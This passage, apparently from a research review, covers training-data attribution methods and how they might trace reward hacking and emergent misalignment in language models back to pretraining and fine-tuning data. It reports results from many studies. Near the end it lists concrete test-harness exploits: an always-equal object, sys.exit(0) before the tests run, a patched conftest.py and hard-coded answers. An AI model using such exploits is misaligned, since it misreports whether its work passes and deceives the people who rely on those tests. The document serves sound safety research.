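The exact derivative of θ* with respect to w is a − b. The influence formula gives the same result when the behaviour is the parameter itself. In that case ∇f = 1, and the Hessian is also 1. The gradient of A's loss at the optimum is θ* − a, so the influence of A is a − θ*. Likewise, the influence of B is b − θ*, and the difference between the two influences is a − b. If a = 10, b = 2 and w = 0.25, the optimum is 4, the influences are 6 and −2, and moving one percentage point of the mixture from B to A raises the optimum by 0.08.

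The formula is exact for a shift of any size here only because both losses curve equally. If A's loss curves three times as sharply, the optimum at w = 0.25 is 6 and the formula gives a slope of about 10.7. These are the predictions from that starting point:

| Share of domain A | Predicted θ | Actual θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 25% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 35% | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| 100% | 14.0 | 10.0 |

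The prediction is good for a ten-point change but overshoots badly when one domain is removed entirely. A developer could therefore use an influence estimate for code to predict whether slightly more code would make a hack more likely, but the same estimate could be quite wrong about a model trained on no code.

Redundancy causes a similar problem. Suppose 500 web pages explain the same way to fool a test runner. Removing any one of them barely changes the model, so each has a tiny influence, but a model trained on none of them might not learn the trick. Matlin and colleagues caution that the scores of separate documents may not add up to the effect of the group.

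A mixing law estimates the same slope by training small models on several mixtures. Attribution doesn't require training on new mixtures and can show which documents within a domain are responsible, but its estimates depend on many more approximations.

### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so it is far too large to store, let alone invert.

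Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats layers as independent. Within each layer, it approximates the curvature using two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters and 10¹² Hessian entries, but EK-FAC stores only about 3 million numbers. This let the team study models with up to 52 billion parameters, though they analyzed only the parameters in one type of layer.

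Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to multiply the inverse Hessian by the behaviour's gradient once, then compared the result with the gradient of each document. Computing those gradients for the whole corpus would take as much computation as pretraining, so they searched only part of it. They sometimes chose 10,000 candidates with a word-matching filter, which favours documents that share vocabulary with the behaviour. At other times they searched unfiltered text and used each document's gradient for dozens of behaviours at once.

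*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which turns a very long list of numbers into a much shorter one while roughly preserving how closely any two gradients align. The curvature matrix for these shorter lists is small enough to invert.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied a similar method, TrackStar, to an 8-billion-parameter model and all 160 billion tokens of its training text. They reduced the gradient of each of 365 million passages to 65,536 numbers. The index is 87 terabytes, but researchers can reuse it to study any number of behaviours. At the same rate, an index of Olmo 3's pretraining data would need about 3,200 terabytes.

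TrackStar also rescales every gradient to the same length, because long, irrelevant passages otherwise tend to rank highly. This makes the rankings much better, but the scores of a domain's passages no longer add up to the domain's effect, because a passage that moves the parameters a lot counts the same as one that barely moves them. A researcher studying the data mixture would have to undo this step.

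### Differentiating through the whole training run

The most accurate method available in 2026, MAGIC, doesn't use the Hessian formula. Training is a long series of arithmetic steps, so in principle a computer can differentiate the final behaviour with respect to the weight of each example. With plain gradient descent, extra weight on z at step t shifts the parameters by −η_t ∇L(z, θ_t), where η_t is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Every later step s multiplies the shift by I − η_s H_s, where H_s is the Hessian at that step and I is the identity matrix. The influence of z through step t on the final model is then

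−∇f(θ_T)ᵀ [(I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{t+1}H_{t+1})] η_t ∇L(z, θ_t).

MAGIC works backwards from the end of training and computes this derivative for all the examples at once. It requires a smooth training process and an exact replay of the original run, but training doesn't need to have reached a minimum.

For each behaviour, MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as the training run. Ilyas and Engstrom report that MAGIC took 15 minutes for one image with a small image classifier, and that TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But MAGIC's compute rises in proportion to the number of behaviours, while the compute for the other two hardly changes. For Olmo 3's larger model, whose pretraining and midtraining stages took 47 days, a single behaviour would take roughly 140 to 235 days on the same cluster.

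Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, found a way to attribute many behaviours with fewer backward passes. Differentiation is linear, so one pass can attribute any weighted combination of behaviours to the training data. For 500 separate predictions by a small language model, accuracy was 0.39 with 50 passes, 0.55 with 100 and 0.995 with 500. A study of reward hacking might avoid this loss of accuracy by averaging the behaviour over 500 coding tasks and attributing the average with a single pass.

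### Checking the estimates by retraining

To find out whether the scores are right, researchers remove some data and train again. The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues defined. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw m random subsets of the training data, S₁ to S_m, all of the same size.
2. Train a new model without each subset and measure the real change in behaviour, Δ(S_j).
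3. Predict each change by adding up the scores of the removed examples, −(1/N) Σ I_f(z) over z in S_j.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the m predictions and the m real changes.

A score of 1 means the method ranks the subsets correctly, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Park and colleagues recommend retraining 100 to 500 models, so the check is practical only for small models or short fine-tuning runs.

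Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared four methods on the same task in their paper on *Bergson*, an open-source library for data attribution. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small, old language model, on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times.

| Method | What it calculates | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The derivative through every training step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | An approximation to that derivative from a few checkpoints | 0.39 |
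| EK-FAC | The Hessian formula at the final checkpoint | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | A similar formula with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

The methods that can handle a pretraining corpus are the least accurate. They rank documents better than chance, but researchers can't rely on the exact order.

Part of the error comes from a wrong assumption about the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates. Many methods assume plain gradient descent, but nearly all language models train with a more complicated rule called AdamW. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) corrected this assumption and compared the estimates with the real effects of leaving out single examples. For GPT-2 at the highest learning rate tested, the correction raised the rank correlation from 0.37 to 0.73. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, it raised the correlation from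 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate, but the corrected estimates reached only 0.28 at the highest. The remaining error grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps left in training, so the estimates are less reliable for documents that a model saw early in pretraining.

An attribution method that almost perfectly predicts the effect of removing random subsets of the data may not predict the effect of changing the mixture. Random subsets of a large corpus have almost the same proportions of code, mathematics and web text as the whole, so removing them hardly tests what happens when the proportions change. The subsets are also usually small, and predictions can be less accurate when more data is removed. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with an image classifier, the exact derivative scored 0.91 when they removed 1% of the data and 0.78 when they removed 5%.

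### Whole domains and whole training runs

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC on both of these harder problems. They trained small models from scratch on a mixture of half web text and half arithmetic, with the arithmetic in four formats. The test problems combined addition and multiplication in an order that never appeared in the training data.

MAGIC failed on a full run of about 30,500 steps. The derivative grew by almost half a percent per step until 45% of the scores were too large for the computer to represent. When the team capped the growth, the linear datamodeling scores in two runs were 0.22 and 0.17, which 12 retrained models per run could not distinguish from chance. On stretches of 100 steps, MAGIC scored between 0.86 and 0.99. On a stretch of 400 steps with a smaller model, it scored −0.08, but the longer stretches also used smaller batches of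 data, so length may not be the only cause of the lower score.

The rankings of individual blocks of text did not carry over when Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser. The correlation between the old and new rankings was never above 0.09. Patterns at the level of whole formats persisted, which is encouraging for research on data mixtures because that research concerns kinds of text rather than particular documents.

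The team then removed each format in turn from a further stretch of training, and counted how many of 200 test problems the model could solve:

| Removed from training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Arithmetic described in words | 144 |
| Code that carries out the steps | 139 |
| Single arithmetic facts | 126 |
| Worked examples | 0 |

The worked examples were essential, but their average influence was close to zero. They were more than twice as common as expected among both the most helpful 5% of blocks and the most harmful 5%, and these effects largely cancelled out. Averaging the scores by domain, as the mixture formula requires, would have shown little sign of their importance. This is a harsh test of the scores, because they covered 100 steps while the removal lasted for eight passes through the data. The worked examples also had the same layout as the test problems,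 so without them the model may have lost the answer format as well as the skill. Still, the result shows that a small average influence doesn't prove a domain is unimportant.

### Documents that state a fact and documents that teach it

To check TrackStar, Chang and colleagues trained the finished 8-billion-parameter model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the target answer rose. They used this test because retraining the model hundreds of times would have taken too much compute.

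A test of TrackStar, a training-data attribution method, used factual prompts, such as one asking which country a certain college is in. In a collection of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, an ordinary keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding sentences that stated the fact. But one training step on the sentences TrackStar chose raised the model's probability of the right answer by 0.90% on average, compared with 0.41% for sentences from the keyword search and 0.52% for sentences labeled as stating the fact.

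Many influential passages supported an answer indirectly. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. For a question about where an Ethiopian man had died, the top passage was a biography of a professor with the same first name, which presumably made an Ethiopian city a more likely answer.

The check has its own bias, because it measures the effect of showing the model a passage once more at the end of training. If the model has already learned a fact well, another statement of it will have little effect, even if the model learned the fact from the first few statements. Matlin and colleagues likewise distinguish what data has contributed from what more of it would add.

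The difference between text that states something and text that teaches it to a model could be even larger for reward hacking. A search for the phrase "reward hacking" would find research papers and news stories. But the text that makes a model more likely to hard-code an answer might be student homework, test files full of dummy objects, or forum replies that suggest commenting out a failing test. A keyword search would miss most of these, so a developer who used one to filter the corpus might remove the wrong documents.

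### Why reward hacking is difficult to attribute

The influence formula requires the gradient of the behaviour, which a hacking rate doesn't directly provide. A researcher can estimate it by sampling rollouts and finding which parameter changes would make the hacks among them more probable. In a version that Quirke and colleagues support, another language model scores each rollout for the behaviour, and this score replaces the reward in GRPO. But if none of the rollouts contains a hack, they all get the same score and the gradient is zero. This would happen often, because many models rarely hack before reinforcement learning.

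Hacking also becomes common only after several more stages of training. An exact calculation would have to follow the effect of a web page through the rest of pretraining, midtraining, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Restricting the calculation to the last stage makes it more accurate but can hide the effect of earlier stages. Lee and colleagues pretrained one small model on code and another on web text, then gave both the same arithmetic training. The model pretrained on code solved 130 of the 200 test problems, and the other solved 26. Attribution within the arithmetic stage scored above 0.99 for both models, but it could only rank the arithmetic data, so it couldn't show the large effect of pretraining on code.

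Reinforcement learning also complicates attribution because the model generates its own training data. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) distinguish how removing a training sample changes later updates from how it changes the rollouts the model produces next. They derived an estimate that includes both effects and tested it over two rounds of training on simulated robots. The linear datamodeling scores were only about 0.19 and 0.22, and leaving out the effect on rollouts made almost no difference.

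That second effect is probably much more important for hacking. If removing some documents halves the chance of a rare hack, the model may first produce it many steps later, or never. A method that assumes smooth changes will handle this badly, and two rounds of robot control are not a good test of this problem.

Attribution can also seem to work when it doesn't. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", and then tried to identify the rollouts responsible. Several methods did more than four times as well as chance, but ranking the training steps by gradient size, without reference to the behaviour, did as well or better in two of three runs. The planted reward created the differences within groups that GRPO learns from, so gradients were large at the steps where it was active.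 How well the methods picked out the right rollouts within a group varied from run to run, and even between two samples from the same model.

*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses approximate attribution to filter the rollouts that a language model trains on. Finding the rollouts responsible for a behavior would not show how pretraining contributed to it, because the model generates those rollouts based on what it learned from earlier data.

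### A target that can be calculated

A researcher can avoid most of these problems by attributing a property of the base model. The researcher collects K coding tasks, each with a hacking solution and an honest solution that both pass the visible tests, and defines

f(θ) = (1/K) Σ [log p(hack | task) − log p(honest | task)].

This has a gradient for any model, even one that has never hacked. If f rises by 0.69, the odds of the hacking text relative to the honest text double on a typical task, since e^0.69 ≈ 2. Grosse and colleagues also used the log-probability of a fixed text. They did this even for answers written by a fine-tuned assistant, because their calculations covered only the pretrained model.

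Almost any Python code in the corpus raises the probability of both the hack and the honest solution, and subtracting the honest solution cancels much of this shared effect. In the task of computing a median, the honest solution sorts a list and the hack returns five stored answers. If this were the only task, tutorials on sorting would seem to discourage cheating because they make the honest solution more likely. Averaging over many different tasks reduces the influence of such coincidences. The two solutions should also be about the same length, since every extra token lowers the log-probability of a text.

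The hacks should come from real rollouts. When Nautiyal artificially placed "QZXBT" at the start of a reply, the resulting target's gradient did not align with the gradients of the same word in the model's own answers, and in one run it pointed the opposite way. A target built from places where the word actually occurred aligned in all three runs. Similarly, a handwritten hack may differ too much from what a model would write during reinforcement learning.

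The difference in log-probabilities still mixes capability, exploit knowledge and propensity. A document that makes the honest solution more likely lowers f without changing the model's propensity to cheat, so researchers should also report the two log-probabilities separately. A second prompt that asks for a hack would help to separate exploit knowledge from propensity. Documents that make the hack more likely under both prompts probably add knowledge of the exploit, while those that do so only under the ordinary prompt are more likely to affect propensity.

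Even a perfect calculation of f would leave out a lot:

- **Other hacks.** The hacking rate depends on every way to cheat, and f covers only the solutions in the collection.
- **The grader.** As Lyu and colleagues found, which exploit takes hold first also depends on how often the grader accepts it.
- **Post-training.** A story about a dishonest AI assistant might have no effect until the model learns to play an assistant, and the base model's f would not register it. Instruction tuning can also hide or remove differences that f does register.
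- **The course of reinforcement learning.** At best, f indicates how common hacks are relative to honest solutions at the start, and onset also depends heavily on the training recipe.

A researcher could test how much these omissions matter with a public model such as Olmo 3. MAGIC could score the documents used in the 100 training steps after a saved midtraining checkpoint, a length at which it has worked well. The researcher would then repeat those steps without the documents that MAGIC scores as raising f the most, and again without an equal number of random documents. Comparing f in the resulting models would test the attribution. To test whether f predicts hacking, the researcher would give each model the same instruction tuning and several runs of reinforcement learning with a faulty grader.

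## What data attribution has found about reasoning and misbehaviour

Most attribution studies of language models concern reasoning, factual knowledge or harmful advice rather than cheating. They still give an idea of which documents attribution picks out and how much a model changes when researchers remove those documents and retrain it.

### Code and procedures in pretraining

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced simple mathematical reasoning back to pretraining data. They studied two Command R models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same text. They sampled 5 million 512-token passages from that text (about 2.5 billion tokens) and used EK-FAC to estimate how much each passage had raised or lowered the probability of the models' answers to 40 factual questions and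 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line and linear equations.

For the smaller model, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential passages for 55% of factual questions but only 7.4% of reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The team found steps of the answers lower in the rankings for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so a lack of suitable passages doesn't explain the difference.

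A passage that influenced a model's answer to one slope question tended to influence its answers to the others in a similar way. For every slope question, the larger model's top 100 passages included at least one that showed how to calculate a slope in code or mathematics. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn general procedures from such passages rather than looking up answers.

Code was over-represented at both the top and the bottom of these rankings. Among the passages that most raised the probability of the models' answers, those from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, were about ten times as common as in the data as a whole, and those from other code sources were about twice as common. This fits Zhao and colleagues' argument that documents mixing code with explanation help reasoning more than code alone. The same sources were similarly over-represented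 among the passages that most reduced the probability of the models' answers. Code clearly matters for reasoning, but these rankings can't show whether adding more of it would help. Its average influence could be small and still hide large effects, as with the worked examples in Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiments.

Ruis and colleagues did not confirm the pretraining results by retraining, but they did run a check on fine-tuning data. Removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy significantly more than removing random ones. Their sample could also have missed rare passages that matter more than any they ranked, though they consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic.

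### Removing the most influential bad advice

Retraining takes much less compute when the data is a small fine-tuning set. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. This caused emergent misalignment, raising the share of misaligned answers to a set of general questions from less than 5% to about 45%.

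To find the training examples responsible, the team sampled ten answers to each question and contrasted the misaligned ones with the aligned ones, so that features common to all the answers cancelled out. They then removed a fifth of the training examples and retrained the model, doing 12 runs for each method of choosing which examples to remove. They used WildGuard, a classifier that rates how harmful a text is, as a simple baseline.

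| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| 20% with the most influence | about 40% |
| 20% with the least influence | almost 55% |
| 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful | no significant change |
| 20% that WildGuard rated least harmful | about 47% |

The influence scores contain information that WildGuard's ratings miss, but removing the most influential fifth of the data prevented only about a ninth of the misalignment, probably because the examples are redundant. A random 5% of the set (about 295 examples) produced at least as much misalignment as the whole set, so the thousands of examples left after filtering were more than enough to teach the same behaviour.

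The choice of examples mattered more when the training set was small. The misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to 60%, depending on which 5% of the data the team used.

The scores partly measure how well an example teaches the narrow task. Models trained only on the least influential fifth gave bad advice in the original domain slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full set. The team also had a language model rate the examples for qualities such as wrongness, subtlety and potential for harm. Wrong and overconfident advice tended to be more influential, but choosing examples by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing them by influence.

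The ranking also depended on the model. When Paulo and colleagues retrained one model with different random seeds, the influence scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, most correlations were 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and some were negative for career and educational advice. Filtering Olmo's data with another model's scores worked less well than using Olmo's own. A developer who identifies the web pages that make one model more likely to cheat therefore can't assume that the same pages matter as much for another model.

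### Attribution to a concept

An influence function can latch onto incidental details of the answer it is asked to explain. In one example, a fine-tuned model gave violent advice about revenge and also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions pointed to training data about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, avoided this by attributing a concept instead of the wording of one answer. Their target is

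f(θ) = v · a(x),

where a(x) is the model's internal activity on a test prompt x, and v is a direction in that activity that represents a trait such as "evil". The rest of the influence formula stays the same.

They also derived a much faster approximation, the vector filter, which scores a training example z as v · a(z), measuring only how strongly the example itself activates the concept. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter and 1,161 seconds with influence functions, not counting the time to estimate the Hessian.

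The team tested these methods on four fine-tuning sets, which covered offensive or abnormal opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistaken solutions to mathematics problems. Half of the examples in each set were harmful. The team removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and had another language model rate how evil its answers were. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four sets. Training on the full insecure code set gave an evil score near 1 out of 100, and training on only its most influential examples gave scores about ten times as high.

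The vector filter worked well for opinions and medical advice but sometimes failed completely for the mathematical mistakes. A wrong sum doesn't resemble an evil answer, so a method that searches for evil text is likely to miss it. Attribution of reward hacking could miss ordinary test code for the same reason.

Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning a Qwen2 model on the full English set raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of conversations that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score but an evil score of only 0.8. The smaller dataset may explain some of the difference in evil scores, since they found that safety generally worsened as the training set grew.

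### A fault in real preference data

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced a harmful behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into the model. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 refused harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning. After preference training, it often complied if the request also included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

They measured how the model's internal activity differed between answers from before and after preference training. They averaged this difference over 150 harmful requests to get a single direction, which they call a probe. They then ranked the 378,000 preference pairs by comparing the probe with the difference between each pair's preferred and rejected answers. In most of the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

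Repeating the preference training without the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, reduced harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs instead reduced harmful answers by 78%, with a small loss in mathematical ability. The probe did better than a gradient-based method and a language model that rated the answers' toxicity, but both did better than the probe when only a small number of pairs were removed. The probe was also cheaper, at about $30 for the whole dataset compared with $320 and $500 for the other two methods.

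The most relevant result for data mixtures came from removing whole sources. Twenty language models wrote the answers in the dataset, and removing the data from the four worst models reduced harmful answers by 84%.

Refusal seems to be unusually easy to trace. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) scored 200 fine-tuning examples by how each would change the internal features that predict refusal in a small Llama model. Retraining without the examples that mainly affected unintended features improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. The paper's explanation of why those examples matter is less well supported, because its simple model of refusal was correct 69.6% of the time on a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome.

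### Behaviours that filtering did not remove

Other habits have been much harder to remove. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the midtrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 25,000 examples of an assistant's answers. They then tried to remove seven behaviours that had become more common, including heavy use of bold text, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid.

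One study ranked training examples with EK-FAC, probes, other measures of internal activity and a language-model judge. Removing the top 10% usually reduced a behaviour no more than removing a random 10%, and removing 25% did little better. Refusal was the main exception. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" along with "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data had no effect on how often the model said that a user's feelings were valid. Deleting every bold marker from the training data didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text.

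Rosser and Lee showed that data attribution methods can work. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove, and then retrained the model.

| Method of choosing what to remove | Risky examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
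| Internal activity | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 163 | 0% |

Each model gave about 800 test answers, so the difference between EK-FAC and random removal could easily be due to chance. EK-FAC did better in Paulo and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because they contrasted misaligned answers with aligned ones.

The table also shows why counting the bad examples a method finds is a poor substitute for retraining the model without them. EK-FAC removed more of the risky examples than the method based on internal activity, but the model retrained after EK-FAC filtering was misaligned twice as often as the other. Some studies judge attribution mainly by detection. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), for example, evaluates a method on tasks such as tracking harmful content and detecting poisoned data. A method that does well on these tasks may still miss the examples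 with the largest effect on behaviour.

Rosser and Lee suspect that filtering failed because the model had already learned most of these behaviours in midtraining, and that fine-tuning only made it act more consistently as an assistant. Consistent with this, training on coding problems alone brought out all the behaviours except refusal, though some were weaker. Filtering also worked somewhat better when they started from a version of Olmo 3 without midtraining. The experiments used a small share of the usual fine-tuning data and updated only a small set of added parameters, so full fine-tuning might give different results.

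If this explanation is right, filtering works best at the stage where a model first learns the behaviour. That would fit *Countdown-Code*, where removing the hacks from the fine-tuning data kept hacking near zero in a model that had not otherwise learned to hack. The explanation also implies that if removing cheating from the fine-tuning data brings no improvement, the model may have learned to cheat earlier.

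### From misaligned models back to web pages

Few studies follow misbehaviour all the way back to pretraining text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, came close, using four Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They relied on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many features that each tend to respond to a recognisable kind of text. The study had four steps:

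1. They fine-tuned each model on harmful advice and, separately, on good advice, and looked for features that were more active in the misaligned version.
2. They artificially strengthened the most promising features in a well-behaved model. About a fifth of these features caused misaligned answers, and one raised the rate in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to 62%. Randomly chosen features hardly ever had this effect.
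3. They ranked a million web pages from an Olmo 3 training mix by how strongly each page activated 23 of the harmful features.
4. They fine-tuned models on the top-ranked pages to see whether this caused misalignment.

The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion posts. Features linked to jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's restrictions) responded to pages about getting around rules. Such pages might be relevant to reward hacking, but the team did not test for it.

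Fine-tuning on 1,000 of the pages, cleaned up and paired with suitable prompts, did not reliably cause misalignment. In the strongest result, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 4.6% of the time, but 32% of its answers were incoherent. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same pages raised the misalignment rate to 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. The rate was 4.0% when the questions and answers were based on random web pages, so the content of the chosen pages contributed to the misalignment.

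Web pages about villains may still be harmful in pretraining despite this result, because millions of pages that a model trains on while its features are still forming may have quite different effects from a thousand pages given to a finished assistant. Vetter and colleagues also describe their attribution as correlational. A page can activate a feature strongly without having helped to form it, so the result doesn't show that the chosen pages created those features. The developers of the four models haven't published their pretraining data, so the Olmo pages are only a stand-in for it.

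It is also unclear whether the synthetic answers worked better because of their question-and-answer format or because a language model wrote them. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that format matters more. Fine-tuning models on human-written answers to chemistry questions posted online caused broad misalignment, particularly when the answers were the most downvoted. Even highly rated answers caused some misalignment, so part of the effect may be a general weakening of safety training.

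Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's internal activity before harmful fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how safely it later answered different questions. This held for both pretrained models and finished assistants. Something in the earlier model therefore affects where misalignment appears, but the researchers didn't trace it to any documents.

According to *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, Anthropic found in 2025 that certain datasets had caused Claude, a production model, to hallucinate information from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI. However, repeating details from a story is very different from exploiting a test.

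### Which rollout taught the behaviour

In October 2026, Nautiyal released BehaviorTrace, the set of tests used in the experiment with the nonsense answer "QZXBT". The tests check whether attribution can find the reinforcement learning rollouts that taught a model a planted behaviour.

Ten fine-tuning examples first introduced the answer "QZXBT". During the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps, about half of the rollouts were eligible for a large bonus if they contained that string. Attribution should find the rollouts that received the bonus.

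Retraining in an earlier, closely matched set-up confirmed that such rollouts cause the behaviour. Removing them lowered the share of test prompts that produced "QZXBT" by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of other rollouts made no difference. So if attribution methods fail to find the responsible rollouts, the methods are at fault.

Across the whole training run, the methods had mostly found the steps at which the bonus was available. Within those steps, every method was about as accurate as random guessing. This was partly unavoidable, because the first version of the test calculated one gradient per step, so all rollouts in a step got the same score.

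Nautiyal then calculated a separate gradient for each rollout, using new samples from a saved model because the original text was not in the logs. At first, ranking rollouts by their probability under the model did at least as well as any gradient method. By this point the model nearly always wrote "QZXBT", so a rollout without it had a low probability.

After correcting for this, Nautiyal measured how often each method ranked a rollout with "QZXBT" above one without it from the same group. Random guessing would score 0.5.

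| Training run | Similarity to the behaviour's gradient | Size of the gradient alone |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Second | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Third | 0.63 | 0.74 |

The first run contradicts the second, which on its own suggests that attribution works and that gradient size doesn't matter. A second set of samples from the same model lowered the second run's score from 0.62 to 0.53, which is indistinguishable from guessing. The behaviour itself appeared in 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts in the three runs.

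These results cover one small model and one planted word. Nautiyal tested only one attribution method with the correction on individual rollouts, so other methods might do better there. The gradient of the planted word was more consistent than the gradient of the whole response, so a study of hacking might get better results by attributing only the lines of code that carry out the hack.

A text search for "QZXBT" would also have found nearly all the right rollouts. Text search would find many test exploits too, because they use recognisable code. Attribution would be more valuable for finding earlier documents that contributed to a hack without containing it.

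### Searching a corpus for known cheats

No published study appears to have traced test-harness exploitation to pretraining documents, whether by data attribution or by searching an open corpus for known cheats and linking the matches to a model's hacking.

A search would be easy to begin. The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace tool finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and Olmo's public training data. Golechha and colleagues used three exploits in the environments where their Olmo models learned to hack, and these would make good search terms. However, similar code has ordinary uses:

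| Exploit | How it passes the tests | Ordinary use of similar code |
|---|---|---|
| An object that always reports being equal | Every comparison with the right answer succeeds | A wildcard in a test where one value doesn't matter |
| `sys.exit(0)` | The program ends and reports success before the tests run | Ending a script normally |
| A modified `conftest.py` file | It changes the reported result to "passed" | Setting up tests or customising their reports |

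A raw count of matches would therefore be a poor measure of cheating. Suppose a search for `sys.exit(0)` finds 100,000 files, and one in 1,000 uses it to avoid a test. The corpus contains 100 examples of the exploit, but a researcher who reads 300 random matches has about a 74% chance of seeing none of them (0.999^300 ≈ 0.74). Researchers could do better by searching for combinations, such as an exit command close to a discussion of failing tests, or by having a language model read every match.

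Even a clear match would show only that the model could have read about the exploit. Chang and colleagues found that the text that states a fact is often not the text that most helps a model learn it, and Ruis and colleagues' results suggest that this gap is wider for reasoning. Exploits may vary in the same way. Patching `conftest.py` requires knowing how a particular file works, so the documents that taught it may well name the file. Hard-coding an expected answer takes no special knowledge. A model could learn it from almost any code that returns a constant, so a search is much less likely to find its source.

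Ruis and colleagues measured what makes a model's worked answer more probable, but not whether a page favours hacks over honest solutions, so their evidence about reasoning can't settle how pretraining data affects reward hacking. Their rankings still make it plausible that a model could learn cheating as a general procedure from code that never mentions it.

Fine-tuning studies have the advantage of actually retraining the model, but their conditions are far from those of pretraining. Harmful examples made up half or all of the data in most emergent misalignment experiments, and researchers measured the result immediately after fine-tuning. In pretraining, an exploit might appear in one document among many millions, with several more stages of training to follow. Most of these studies also measured harmful answers to questions, which a model can give without being more likely to cheat by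 editing a test file.

Experiments that add synthetic documents, such as Anthropic's, also don't show whether web pages already in a corpus have a similar effect.

Removing whole sources, as Xiao and Aranguri did, may be the most practical way to find out whether part of the data mixture affects reward hacking. A team could repeat Olmo 3's midtraining several times, each time replacing one source of code or reasoning traces with other text, and compare how readily each version learns to reward hack. This would not identify individual documents, but it would test each source's effect directly and avoid the weaknesses of attribution scores.
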